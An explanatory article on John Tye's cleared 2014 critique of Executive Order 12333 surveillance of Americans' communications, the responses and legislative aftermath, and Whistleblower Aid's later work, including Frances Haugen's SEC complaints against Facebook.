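# John Tye, Executive Order 12333 and Whistleblower Aid

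## Executive Order 12333 and Tye's argument against it

John Napier Tye is an American lawyer and former State Department official who argued publicly in 2014 that US surveillance abroad violates the Constitution by collecting Americans' communications. The legal basis for that surveillance is Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential order that sets the rules for US intelligence agencies. Tye raised his objection with inspectors general and Congress, then published it in a newspaper article that the government had cleared. In 2017 he co-founded Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law office that helps people report wrongdoing without breaking the law.

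From January 2011 to April 2014, Tye worked in the State Department's human rights bureau, where he was section chief for Internet freedom and held a top-secret clearance. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, gave classified documents to journalists. American diplomats then had to answer for the NSA while negotiating resolutions on the right to privacy in New York and Geneva, so an NSA liaison officer briefed them on what the agency was doing. Tye told VICE News that during this period he learned of practices he believed were unconstitutional.

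He has always refused to describe them, because he distinguishes whistleblowing from leaking. In an interview for Federal News Network's *New whistleblower non-profit looks to raise protections, lower barriers to legal resources*, Tye defined whistleblowing as reporting and exposing lawbreaking by government agencies or officials, and leaking as giving classified information to someone not authorised to receive it. He pictures the two as overlapping circles. An employee who reports an illegal program to an inspector general is only whistleblowing, while an official who gives a reporter a secret to win a policy dispute is only leaking. Someone who exposes real lawbreaking by giving classified papers to the press is doing both, and Snowden's defenders would put Snowden in this group. Tye meant to avoid leaking altogether, so in public he could explain what the law lets the NSA do, but not what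 he knew the NSA to be doing.

### The order and the statutes beside it

Intelligence wiretaps inside the United States fall under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 1978 after agencies had spied on Americans for political ends. The government must get a warrant from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA court) and show probable cause that its target is an agent of a foreign power. Congress deliberately left interception abroad out of the act. In December 2013, the President's Review Group, which Barack Obama had appointed after the Snowden disclosures, quoted the House's original explanation that "standards and procedures for overseas surveillance may have to be different". Ronald Reagan set those standards and procedures in Executive Order 12333 of 4 December 1981.

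An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can rewrite it, as George W. Bush did in 2003, 2004 and 2008, according to *Executive Order 12333*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group. Under the closing clause of the current text, the White House's *Executive Order 12333*, the order gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court. Yet the NSA conducts most of its signals intelligence, meaning what it learns by intercepting communications, on the authority of the order alone. In a June 2013 factsheet, the NSA wrote that FISA "only regulates a subset" of this work. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained the factsheet through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, and The Intercept reported on it.

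Part 2 of the order lets an agency collect, keep or share information about a U.S. person (a citizen, a permanent resident, or an American company or association) only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. These minimization procedures set how long an agency may keep information it has collected about Americans, who may search it and who may see it. Section 2.3 limits the attorney general's discretion by listing ten kinds of information that the procedures "shall permit" agencies to collect, retain and disseminate. Item (c) covers anything an agency obtains in a lawful investigation into foreign intelligence, counterintelligence, international drugs or international terrorism.

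After Snowden's disclosures, most public attention went to two other powers. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the government used court orders to collect call records in bulk from telephone companies. Those records were metadata, which showed which number had called which but included no audio. Congress ended the bulk program in 2015 and the authority lapsed in 2020, as Julia Angwin recounted in The Markup's *Raising the Alarm (Again) on NSA Domestic Spying* (2021). Under Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, the NSA obtains the content of calls and e-mails of foreigners abroad from service providers inside the United States. Since the same 2008 law, the government has also needed a FISA court warrant to target a U.S. person anywhere in the world.

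| Authority | Place of collection | Content or metadata | Court approval | Reporting to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215 bulk program (ended 2015) | Inside the US | Telephone metadata | FISA court orders to companies | Oversight under the statute |
| Ordinary FISA warrant | Inside the US; since 2008 also for U.S. persons abroad | Content | Individual warrant on probable cause | Half-yearly reports on significant court decisions |
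| Section 702 | Inside the US, aimed at foreigners abroad | Content | Yearly approval of target categories and procedures | Half-yearly reports, plus yearly agency reviews |
| Executive Order 12333 | Outside the US | Both | None, unless the target is a U.S. person | The order sets no schedule; the intelligence committees receive new procedures |

Tye slightly overstated his case on reporting. He wrote that agencies never need to report such collection to Congress, but the order obliges agency heads to cooperate with congressional oversight as the law requires. Dianne Feinstein, then chair of the Senate intelligence committee, was more precise in an August 2013 statement reproduced by EPIC. She said the committee "does not receive the same number of official reports" on this work as on surveillance under FISA, which still supports Tye's argument that oversight is thin.

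### An e-mail from New York to New Jersey

Tye's *Meet Executive Order 12333*, which the Washington Post published on 18 July 2014, opens with a call he received from the White House counsel's office that March. He had drafted a speech for his superior with a line saying that citizens who disliked the scope of signals intelligence could "change the policy through our democratic process". The office told him that this was untrue and instructed him to write about "our laws and policies" in general. Tye concluded that some practices were so secret, even from members of Congress, that voters had no means of changing them.

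Tye conceded that nobody may target a U.S. person under the order without going to court. But an American's communications can end up in the NSA's files while someone else is the target, which the agency calls incidental collection. The Review Group compared this to police tapping a suspected drug dealer's phone, which also records innocent people who happen to call. Police normally purge the references to those people afterwards, but Tye pointed out that Section 2.3(c) lets an intelligence agency keep them, even if it doesn't suspect the American of anything. (The word "incidentally" appears in item (i), on evidence of crimes, rather than in item (c), which is if anything broader than Tye's paraphrase.) The order also sets no limit on the volume of incidental collection. Tye joked that it might need its own power plant, noting that the NSA was building a data centre in Utah, five times the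 size of the Capitol, that would reportedly use $40 million of electricity a year.

Tye allowed that all this may have been tolerable when most American communications stayed inside the country, but they no longer do. If an American in New York e-mails an American in New Jersey, and neither is suspected of anything, the NSA would have to comply with FISA to intercept the message from a cable in Manhattan for intelligence purposes. But large e-mail providers such as Google and Yahoo keep copies on "mirror" servers around the world, so the same message probably also reaches Brazil, Japan and Britain. If the NSA is tapping the line to one of those servers in a lawful foreign intelligence investigation, it collects the copy along with everything else. It needs no warrant for the sender or the recipient because it has not targeted either of them, and it needs no approval from the FISA court for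 the operation because the interception took place abroad. Section 2.3(c) allows it to keep the text as well as the addresses, and no one has to notify Google. Under an NSA directive that the director of national intelligence had recently declassified, the agency may hold the message for five years.

The set-up is realistic. The Intercept lists the siphoning of traffic from Google's and Yahoo's overseas data centres among the programs that rely on the order.

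By applying the same steps to a whole country's e-mail, the government can store a large share of Americans' online communications without a warrant, suspicion or outside check. Tye holds that this violates the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. He relies on the Constitution because, by his own account, the order permits the practice. His argument can draw on section 2.8, under which the order does not authorise anything unconstitutional.

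Collecting Americans' data abroad does not by itself exempt the government from the Fourth Amendment. The Review Group noted that every federal appeals court to consider the matter had applied the amendment to searches of US citizens abroad, though the Supreme Court had never ruled on it directly. It is harder to say what the amendment requires when the government was lawfully targeting someone else. One recent decision depended on what officials did with the data after collecting it. Koprowski (2025), in *FBI Tactics Criticized by Federal Court Ruling on Warrantless Spying*, reported that a federal judge in New York had found a warrantless review of an NSA database for material on a city resident unconstitutional. That case arose under Section 702, so it supports Tye's argument only by analogy.

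The word "incidental" does not fit the example well. The Review Group uses it for collection that happens when an American talks to a target, and nobody in the New York–New Jersey exchange is a target or is talking to one. The NSA would acquire that e-mail only if it collected in bulk, taking a whole stream and sorting it later, or if a targeted tap caught more than it should. The second has happened. In 2011 Judge John Bates of the FISA court found that the NSA's tapping of Internet backbone lines under Section 702 had brought in tens of thousands of wholly domestic communications, because messages travel in bundles and the NSA acquired the whole bundle when one message in it was to or from a target. Bates refused to let this continue under the existing rules. The government rewrote them, and the NSA deleted everything it had acquired from those lines. No judge can intervene in this way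 when the NSA taps lines abroad under Executive Order 12333.

Tye was not the first insider to raise the problem. Recommendation 12 of the Review Group looks like a proposal about Section 702, but it extends to "any other authority" for intercepting foreigners abroad, and a member of the group confirmed to Tye that it had chosen those words to take in the order. It would have the government:

- purge information about a U.S. person on detection, unless the information has foreign intelligence value or could prevent serious harm to others;
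- never use such information as evidence against that person;
- search its holdings for a particular American's communications only to prevent death or serious injury, or with a warrant based on probable cause of involvement in international terrorism.

Tye reported seeing an unclassified document in which the White House conceded that the recommendation would require "significant changes" to practice under the order and indicated no plans to make them. Charlie Savage (2014) disclosed in *Reagan-Era Order on Surveillance Violates Rights, Says Departing Aide* that his newspaper, The New York Times, had obtained an internal document with the same phrase. Tye told VICE News that Obama could solve the matter "with a stroke of his pen" by writing the recommendation into the order.

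That remedy does not fully address the problem, because it governs only what happens to communications after they are collected. Purging them "upon detection" also requires someone to notice that a message belongs to an American, and the Review Group itself warned that an e-mail address or telephone number often doesn't show this. The group also considered "foreign intelligence value" a vague test that could easily lead agencies to keep private information, yet it used that test in its own recommendation.

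### Joel's reply

Alexander Joel, the civil liberties protection officer for the director of national intelligence, gave the official response on 18 August 2014 in *The Truth About Executive Order 12333*. He commended Tye for using the proper processes and discussed the minimization procedures, whose details Tye had admitted he did not know. The attorney general must approve these procedures. The NSA's own version, United States Signals Intelligence Directive 18, generally forbids keeping communications for more than five years. Analysts may not search the agency's holdings with an American's name, telephone number or e-mail address except in narrow circumstances, such as when the attorney general finds that the person is an agent of a foreign power. Intelligence reports routinely replace Americans' names with labels such as "U.S. Person 1".

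Joel also described several layers of oversight. Inspectors general, lawyers, compliance staff and privacy officers within the NSA, the Defense Department and the director's office monitor the NSA's work. The Justice Department, the president's Intelligence Oversight Board and the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board provide outside oversight, and Congress has the power to oversee and fund the work.

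He also corrected Tye's claim that none of Obama's reforms would affect this kind of collection. Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), which Obama issued in January 2014, covers signals intelligence under the order. It requires agencies to tailor their collection as far as feasible, limits the uses of data gathered in bulk, and extends some safeguards to people of every nationality.

Joel's best point is the restriction on searching, which is fairly close to the third part of Recommendation 12, except that the attorney general takes the place of a judge. The five-year limit is a weaker point, because Tye had cited the same limit, from the same directive, as evidence of how long the NSA may keep an innocent person's mail. All the layers of oversight except Congress belong to the executive branch, and Tye's complaint was precisely that the executive supervises itself. The Electronic Frontier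 Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, calls the protections in Directive 18 window-dressing. It points to a separate set of rules for metadata, which the NSA has used to map Americans' social networks.

Joel was right that PPD-28 applies, but Machtiger (2021), in *Fixing PPD-28*, found that its treatment of "bulk" and "targeted" collection still allows agencies to gather data on a massive scale. Marcy Wheeler, a national security writer, argued in emptywheel's *The Truth Missing from Alexander Joel's "Truth" About EO 12333* that the directive shows how widely the NSA collects in bulk, and that a promise not to "target" Americans offers little comfort when the agency does so. She added that Joel had not addressed Tye's point that technology now lets the NSA pick up Americans' data overseas.

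Tye had answered this defence five days before Joel's piece appeared. Whatever the rules on use might be, he told Savage, "this system could be abused in the future", because one branch of government both holds the data and writes the rules in secret. A ban on searching for a woman's e-mail doesn't keep it out of the database, and if it is there, she depends on the ban staying in force. The same worry could apply to any government archive, including the one under Section 702, but the FISA court must approve changes to the Section 702 procedures, while changes to the rules under the order need only the attorney general's signature.

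### The facts that secrecy withholds

Anyone can read the order and form a view on whether an attorney general is an adequate substitute for a judge, but outsiders cannot tell how many of Americans' communications the NSA collects. Joel wrote that surveillance of foreigners will inevitably collect "some communications about Americans", while Tye wrote of a large portion of Americans' online communications. Joel gave no figure, and Tye's belief rested partly on classified facts that he could not publish. Outsiders also cannot tell how often the NSA picks up purely domestic e-mail abroad, or how much of it the NSA keeps past the five-year limit under an exception.

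Even an official number would need careful reading, because it would depend on what the NSA counts as "collected". The Intercept found a 2004 handbook in which the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, distinguishes "gathered" information from "collected" information. Gathered information becomes collected only when someone takes a deliberate step towards using or keeping it. If the NSA used the same definition, it could hold a great deal of information that it didn't count as collected.

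Later documents supported Tye on one disputed fact. General Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, had said that the agency ended a bulk program for Americans' e-mail metadata in 2011 to protect civil liberties. Tye observed that Alexander never claimed the NSA had stopped obtaining such data, only that it no longer used the Patriot Act to do so, and he advised Americans to "dig deeper". He also raised the possibility that Section 215 merely filled in whatever the NSA could not get overseas. In November 2015 the New York Times obtained an inspector general's report that listed four reasons for ending the e-mail program, three of them redacted. The fourth, according to Common Dreams' *New Docs Reveal NSA Never Ended Bulk Email Collection* (2015), was that "other authorities" could meet some of the same needs, including through bulk collection in other countries. Timothy Edgar, a privacy official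 under Bush and Obama, read the report as showing that the NSA could get all the Internet metadata it needed through foreign collection, according to The Washington Times (2015). The report bears out Tye's hint about e-mail metadata, but it does not show how much content the NSA holds or that Section 215 was only a supplement.

By 2021 the public still did not know how many Americans' messages the NSA was storing. Two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Ed Felten, had proposed that the NSA tag data about U.S. persons so that it could recognise the data and suppress it as its rules require. The Markup reported that the board did not adopt the idea.

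## How Tye went public without leaking, and what followed

On 17 January 2014, Barack Obama announced changes to NSA surveillance in a speech that left out Executive Order 12333. VICE News reported that Tye began to press his objections after that. He complained to his supervisors, decided to look for work outside government, and contacted Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer with long experience of whistleblower cases. In March, the White House counsel's office made Tye change his speech draft. He resigned in April and went on to work for Avaaz, an international campaigning organisation.

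Tye needed a lawyer because he could easily have committed a crime by accident. He knew classified facts about the practice he wanted to criticise, and the administration was prosecuting an unprecedented number of people under the Espionage Act for disclosing secrets. "If I did say the wrong thing I could go to prison," he said that July, according to the transcript of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Public Meeting* (2014). In The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021), he said he had spent about $13,000 on lawyers and felt lucky that he knew some and could pay them. That experience later led him to co-found Whistleblower Aid.

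### Complaints behind closed doors

Tye took his complaint to the inspectors general of the State Department and the NSA, who investigate wrongdoing within their own agencies, and to staff of the House and Senate intelligence committees. They could all lawfully hear classified information, so he could tell them what he believed the NSA was doing.

Accounts differ on the order in which Tye approached officials. At the July meeting, he said that he first saw the State Department's inspector general and then staff from both committees. He said he then left the government and the NSA invited him in about two weeks later, but that he would have to check the dates. VICE News, which had interviewed him and Zaid, placed the committees before both inspectors general. In *Alumnus defends Frances Haugen's call for change*, an interview by Min, Hawk and Randolph for his old school's newspaper, Tye put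 both inspectors general before the committees. The July version is probably the best guide, because Tye was answering a direct question about events only a few months old.

James Dempsey, a member of the oversight board, asked at the meeting whether the board could see a copy of the complaint. There was no copy because Tye had made the complaint orally, having no access to a classified computer on which to write it. "There are presumably notes," Tye said. If so, the offices that received the complaint held the only record of it.

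Using authorised channels kept Tye within the law but did not guarantee that he would escape punishment. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, reminded the board of several NSA employees and a congressional staff member who had spent hundreds of hours helping inspectors general investigate domestic surveillance. Officials then referred them to the Justice Department as suspects in a leak that someone else had made, and FBI agents raided their homes at daybreak. Bill Binney, one of the employees, said an agent pointed a pistol at his head while he was in the shower.

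Congress had added protections for intelligence staff in an act that Obama signed on 7 July 2014, months after Tye's first complaints. Devine thought the protections too narrow because they covered only disclosures made through certain internal channels or to the intelligence committees. Tye's resignation probably protected him more, because an agency cannot dismiss or demote someone who has already left. He still held a top-secret clearance, however, and told VICE News that he was "obviously a target".

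### Three weeks of prepublication review

Tye wrote his article by hand and submitted it to the State Department and the NSA, which took about three weeks to check it for classified information. Zaid was ready to sue if the agencies delayed the article or forced Tye to withhold material, but, as he told VICE News, "They didn't redact a damn thing." The Washington Post published the article on 18 July.

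The review gave Tye strong protection against a charge of leaking, because the agencies whose secrets were at stake had approved the text. Their approval did not mean they agreed with the article. A State Department official said the department had checked only for classified information, and declined to discuss or confirm the article's specifics.

Because Tye did not leak classified information, he could not give a real example of the practice he was complaining about. The e-mail he described, sent from New York to New Jersey, was hypothetical. Readers had to take his classified evidence on trust, and officials could respond by describing their rules without defending a particular program.

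The agencies had cleared only the article, so Tye remained at risk whenever he spoke about it. He would talk to a reporter only if someone else was listening who could confirm what he had said. Before his interview with VICE News, he warned that he would not discuss classified information "even [if it's] been on the front page of the Washington Post", because publication does not declassify a secret.

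On 23 July he was the last of six speakers at the oversight board's meeting. He wanted the NSA to immediately purge any Americans' communications it collected incidentally. Elisebeth Collins Cook, a board member, asked how that would work, and whether analysts would have to open messages they would otherwise never read to find out if an American had written them. Tye replied that he did not know enough about the technical mechanisms to answer helpfully. Patricia Wald, another member, supported him by pointing out that analysts constantly judge what counts as intelligence.

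Cook then asked Tye whether he would purge the messages regardless of their intelligence value. Tye said yes, and called this "the exact same" proposal as the Review Group's Recommendation 12. But the Review Group had made exceptions, including one for foreign intelligence value. Tye's version is simpler but harder to defend, and he may not have noticed the difference.

The members were still warm toward him. Rachel Brand applauded him for following the rules but was careful not to say whether she agreed with him. Tye later told Min and colleagues that the government had "complimented" him because his conduct left it nothing to attack. Avoiding such attacks is a benefit of the lawful route, though officials could praise his conduct without changing the program.

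### Would a leak have achieved more?

Zaid thought Tye had shown what Snowden should have done. He believed Snowden's leaks had probably put intelligence officers in danger. He said he could have sued on behalf of Snowden, or of a member of Congress using what Snowden knew, without naming Snowden at first. Techdirt's *Ex-State Department Official Reveals That Everyone's Focused On The Wrong NSA Surveillance* (2014) also said that Tye had done exactly what the NSA's defenders tell critics to do.

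Jesselyn Radack, one of Snowden's lawyers, thought both men had done the right thing. She said that Snowden had also raised concerns internally, in e-mails that the NSA claims to have no record of. She thought a complaint to the agency's inspector general would have been "a dead end", because the office would have told Snowden that he had misread the law. She predicted that "absolutely nothing" would come of Tye's disclosure, and thought it would have had more staying power if he had been able to illustrate the abuse. Zaid answered that the article was only an "initial salvo".

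Others took positions between these two. Ben Wizner, who led Snowden's legal team, called Tye's actions "entirely admirable" and said that not every whistleblower could be expected to take the risks Snowden took. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, doubted that a disclosure that followed the classification rules could have as much impact as a leak.

Tye's case cannot settle the argument, because he went public after Snowden's leaks. The NSA briefed him because of them, and they had already exposed the tapping of Google's and Yahoo's data centres, so readers had reason to find his hypothetical e-mail plausible. Even Zaid conceded that Snowden had "probably" made the process easier for Tye. A lawful complaint about an unknown program, with no leaked documents in circulation, would have been a much harder test.

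Tye's most visible effect was on people who were already campaigning. On the day his article appeared, Alex Abdo of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called it important in *The NSA's Other Privacy Loophole* (Abdo, 2014). Six weeks later, Access and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2014) quoted it when they asked the oversight board to widen its inquiry. Campaigners could now quote a former official without relying on a stolen document.

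Rights groups also had other material, some of it stronger. In late August The Intercept published Snowden documents about ICREACH, a search engine through which the NSA shared communications records with other agencies. When rights groups wrote jointly to Obama about the order soon afterwards, Amie Stepanovich of Access told The Intercept (2014) that the ICREACH revelations had "helped bring this effort together". In September the ACLU released its NSA documents, including the factsheet on FISA and a surveillance manual in which the NSA called the order the "primary source" of its intelligence-gathering authority, Common Dreams (2014) reported. These documents confirmed, in the agency's own words, the reliance on the order that Tye could only assert.

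### The five-year limit in Section 309

By the time Tye's article appeared, the House intelligence committee had written to tell him that it had reviewed his allegations and taken "the action it deems appropriate". It didn't say what the action was, if any. Zaid came away from the Senate committee thinking that its staff "knew all of this and more" and weren't concerned.

Yet in December 2014 Congress did legislate on the order. Section 309 of the Intelligence Authorization Act, now in the U.S. Code as *Procedures for the retention of incidentally acquired communications*, applies when an agency intercepts private communications without a court order or similar legal process and can reasonably expect to pick up Americans' messages. The agency may not keep such messages for more than five years unless one of seven exceptions applies. It may keep one longer if it has determined that the contents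 are foreign intelligence, for instance, or if the head of the agency certifies to the intelligence committees that national security requires it. Another exception covers "enciphered" messages, so the five-year limit may not protect Americans who encrypt their e-mail.

This fell far short of an immediate purge, and the NSA's rules already set the same limit. The House Intelligence Committee acknowledged in its *Fact sheet on H.R. 4681, The Fiscal Year 2015 Intelligence Authorization Act* that the executive branch "already follows procedures along these lines". EFF welcomed the section as one of the first times Congress had publicly confronted spying under the order, but complained that it preserved the status quo.

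Justin Amash, a Republican congressman, thought the section did something worse by giving Congress's first statutory approval to a practice that had rested on presidential authority alone. He argued that it did so by requiring agencies to adopt procedures that "shall permit the acquisition, retention, and dissemination" of these communications. The House committee and EFF both denied that the section granted any new power. Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence, agreed with them at a Cato Institute conference that December, where he also said that the agencies hadn't wanted the section, according to emptywheel's *Section 309* (2014).

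The agencies' objections are odd if the section only wrote existing practice into law. Part of the explanation may be that some of them had not updated their rules since Reagan's time. In emptywheel's *The Emergency EO 12333 Fix*, Marcy Wheeler suspected that those agencies would now have to work under tighter limits. The change also affects the NSA, because an attorney general can no longer abolish the five-year limit by approving new procedures. That partly addresses Tye's worry about future abuse, but it does not change the collection itself.

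It is unclear whether Tye influenced the section. He had met the Senate committee's staff in the spring, and the committee approved an early version of the section by 15 votes to none on 29 July, eleven days after his article. But the committee had started work on the bill early in the year, and its explanation of the section, in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2015* (2014), does not mention him.

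Others had raised the problem before Tye. In an August 2013 statement, which EPIC quotes, Dianne Feinstein promised to pay more attention to surveillance under the order. In February 2014 Senator Mark Udall asked at a hearing what would happen if the NSA found that it had picked up "a vast trove" of Americans' information under the order. When Wheeler raised this with Litt, he agreed that Section 309 was about such material. Wheeler traced the section to a House bill from March 2014, and the bill to the oversight board's concerns about outdated rules. Tye's private briefing may have added to the pressure on the committee, but nobody involved has said so.

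The same act also requires the director of national intelligence to report to the intelligence committees every year on violations of law or executive order, including violations of Executive Order 12333. This addresses a small part of Tye's complaint that Congress heard too little. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence United States Senate* (2015) attributes the committee's hearings on changes to FISA to Snowden's leaks and the declassifications that followed, but it does not attribute either of these provisions to them.

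Tye was still arguing in public when the act passed. At the Cato conference he debated Alexander Joel, who said that the NSA collected only a small fraction of Internet traffic. Tye called that disingenuous, since about 80 per cent of traffic is material such as Netflix films, and the NSA could collect much of the rest while the fraction still looked small. Joel also accepted that PPD-28 does not limit bulk collection itself. Tye could debate a senior official in person because he had broken no law, whereas Snowden had to address the same conference from Russia.

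### The oversight board's review and later changes

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was already turning to the order before Tye spoke at its July 2014 meeting. David Medine, the chairman, opened the meeting by announcing that the board was pressing agencies to update their rules, some three decades old, on Americans' information, and was considering how to examine the order more broadly. A speaker from EPIC asked for a full review shortly before Tye spoke. Tye strengthened a case the board had begun to accept, and he offered to give its members classified details in private.

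Lawfare's *PCLOB Takes on Executive Order 12333 Surveillance* reported that the board later voted on a plan to review counterterrorism activities under the order. The plan was narrower than Tye's complaint, which concerned all kinds of foreign intelligence collection. The review ended in 2021 with a 26-page public report, much of it about the order's history and the agencies' rules, while the board's detailed studies stayed classified. Travis LeBlanc, a board member, had voted against the study of XKEYSCORE, an NSA system for searching intercepted Internet traffic. He objected that his colleagues had described the system instead of scrutinising it. Outside groups criticised the public report.

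One of the board's classified studies, on the CIA, did lead to a disclosure. In February 2022, Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich, who had learned the details from that study, released a letter revealing that the CIA had been collecting data in bulk under the order, outside the laws Congress had passed to govern such surveillance. The letter bore out Tye's broader warning that agencies could use the order to avoid FISA's limits, though he had written about the NSA. His 2014 appearance contributed, if at all, only by encouraging a review the board was already considering.

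The largest change to the rules followed a European court case. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States, partly because surveillance under Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 lacked adequate limits. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had begun the case after Snowden's disclosures. Joe Biden responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which requires signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate, tells agencies to prefer targeted collection to bulk collection, and creates a special court for complaints from people in approved foreign countries. Tye's part in these changes is harder to trace than Snowden's.

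Biden's order does little for the New Yorker in Tye's example. The limits on bulk collection may reduce how much of an American's e-mail the NSA picks up, but the complaints court is for foreigners, and nothing in the order requires the NSA to delete a New Yorker's e-mail when it finds one. The oversight board issued a report on Biden's order in 2025, the same year Donald Trump removed three of its members and left it without a quorum.

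Executive Order 12333 remains in force in 2026. Section 2.3(c) still stands, and no president has written Recommendation 12 into the order.

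## Whistleblower Aid and its technology cases

On 18 September 2017, Tye and Zaid launched Whistleblower Aid with advertisements on Washington's Metro trains and mobile billboards that circled the White House and the headquarters of the CIA and the NSA. They had raised more than $100,000 towards a goal of $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *New group offers leakers free attorneys, financial help if they’re fired* (2017). They wanted whistleblowers rather than leakers as clients, and Zaid described the office in Government Executive's *New Whistleblower Group Offers Legal Alternative to Leaking* (2017) as a way for public servants to report wrongdoing without exposing themselves to prosecution.

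Tye hoped other officials would follow his example, according to Washingtonian (2017). The new office would help federal employees, contractors and members of the armed forces who lacked the legal contacts and money he had drawn on.

Whistleblower Aid offered its clients free lawyers and coaching for interviews and congressional testimony. Tye told Federal News Network that it would also help clients who lost their jobs with employment claims, rent or mortgage payments, job searches and counselling. Clients had to contact the office through SecureDrop, a system for sending messages and files anonymously, because it did not accept e-mails, phone calls, texts or letters. They reached SecureDrop through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. The office modified its SecureDrop to filter out classified documents and directed people who held such material to investigators with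 security clearances.

Some of this has changed. AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid*, a directory entry by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, lists no financial support among the office's services. Clients still pay no fees, but the office takes a small share of any reward from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The office has also expanded beyond government cases. By 2019, Tye was representing Signe Swenson, a former Massachusetts Institute of Technology fundraiser, in the controversy over the university's ties to Jeffrey Epstein, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Wake of MIT-Epstein News, ‘Whistleblower Aid’ Sees Uptick in Informants* (2019). About half of the office's cases now come from technology.

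Libby Liu, a specialist in human rights and Internet freedom, has been chief executive of Whistleblower Aid since April 2021. Andrew Bakaj, a former intelligence officer, is its chief legal counsel. The organization lists Tye as a board member.

### Why Haugen went to the SEC

In spring 2021, Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager who left the company that May, contacted Tye through a mutual acquaintance. She had access to tens of thousands of pages of internal documents and wanted legal protection and a way to release them. Tye's team gave her the alias "Sean", according to The New York Times' *Whistle-Blower Says Facebook ‘Chooses Profits Over Safety’*. Their first conversation was on the encrypted calling app Signal, so the office had evidently relaxed its ban on calls.

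Tye first advised Haugen to file with the SEC. She hesitated, he told The Markup, because she didn't want to take an adversarial approach to the company. He told her that filing would protect her against retaliation and that the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to act on what she had.

The second reason depends on a legal theory. Under American law, Haugen had no obvious place to report that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made some teenagers feel worse about their bodies. But Facebook is a publicly traded company, so it may not mislead investors about anything material, meaning anything that could be expected to affect how they trade or vote their shares. If Facebook knew about a harm and publicly denied it, the denial could break securities law even if the harm itself broke no law.

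Haugen's lawyers therefore had to explain why investors would care about unhappy teenagers. Their complaint on the subject gave three reasons, which Just Security's *SEC Complaints* sets out. Parents and teenagers who learned the truth might use the platforms less, which would reduce advertising revenue. Some investors would refuse on ethical grounds to own the shares. Others would avoid them for fear that regulators would intervene.

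Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC must also reward a person who voluntarily gives it original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The reward is between 10 and 30 per cent of what the SEC collects. By 2020 whistleblowers' reports had led to $2.7 billion in sanctions, and the SEC had paid about $500 million in rewards. It issued 14 more award orders between 22 and 30 September 2026, according to Smoak (2026) in *SEC Continues Flood of Whistleblower Awards*.

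The advice on retaliation follows from a Supreme Court ruling, *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. The company fired him, and he sued under Dodd-Frank, which forbids retaliation against whistleblowers. The court ruled against him unanimously because he had never reported anything to the SEC, and the act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports a securities violation to the SEC. An employee who complains only to a manager, or only to Congress, does not meet that definition.

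Tye slightly overstated the effect of filing when he told The Markup that it triggers the protections of both Dodd-Frank and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Sarbanes-Oxley already protects employees of listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Under that law, an employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and can recover lost pay. Dodd-Frank is stronger because it lets the employee go directly to court, allows years to do so and doubles the lost pay.

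Neither act fit Haugen's situation exactly, because she had already left her job when she became known. Julia Angwin of The Markup asked Tye whether employment laws could still protect her. He expected that they would, because courts had applied other statutes to retaliation against former employees. One of his examples was the law that rewards people who report fraud against the government, but federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether it covers such retaliation.

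### The eight complaints

Whistleblower Aid filed eight complaints for Haugen. Each one set Facebook's public statements against its internal records, as Just Security's summary shows.

| Subject | What Facebook said publicly | What the complaint alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | Mark Zuckerberg told Congress he did not believe the platforms harmed children | 13% of teenage girls on Instagram said it worsened thoughts of suicide and self-injury; 17% said it worsened eating problems |
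| Attack on the Capitol, 6 January 2021 | It removed content that incited violence | It acted on as little as 1% of violent speech |
| Ethnic violence abroad | It was taking "the right corrective actions" after Myanmar | It lacked the language skills to catch some inciting content |
| Prominent accounts | The same rules applied to everyone | A program called XCheck covered nearly a million accounts and pages, and staff reviewed under 10% of their content |
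| News feed ranking | A 2018 change put friends and family first | The change helped outrage and misinformation spread |
| Human trafficking | It prevented such abuse | Its researchers found people using the platform to coordinate domestic servitude |
| User numbers | Duplicate accounts made up 5–10% of monthly users | It charged advertisers without allowing for the duplicates |
| Hate speech | It proactively removed over 90% of what it identified | It removed as little as 3–5% of all hate speech |

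The complaint about user numbers is the closest to an ordinary securities case, because the value of Facebook's shares depends on advertising revenue. The hate speech complaint has an unusually direct link to investors. In 2021 shareholders proposed an evaluation of how Facebook handled false and divisive content, and the company called this unnecessary, citing its high rate of proactive detection. That rate may not contradict a low rate of removal, since a company could itself find 90 per cent of the hate speech it removes and still remove only 5 per cent of the total. The SEC would have to show that the detection rate misled investors, which is harder than showing that it was false.

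Lawyers doubted that the SEC would pursue the complaints against Facebook. It would need to prove that Facebook's statements were false or misleading, that the company knew this, and that the statements were material, according to Axios' *New complaints unlikely to hobble Facebook* (2021). David Rosenfeld, a former senior SEC enforcement official, said in Fox Business' *Facebook Whistleblower’s Claims Test SEC’s Reach* that this was traditionally "not the kind of thing the SEC would be looking at". A commentator for Thomson Reuters read redacted copies of the complaints and remained sceptical that they described securities fraud.

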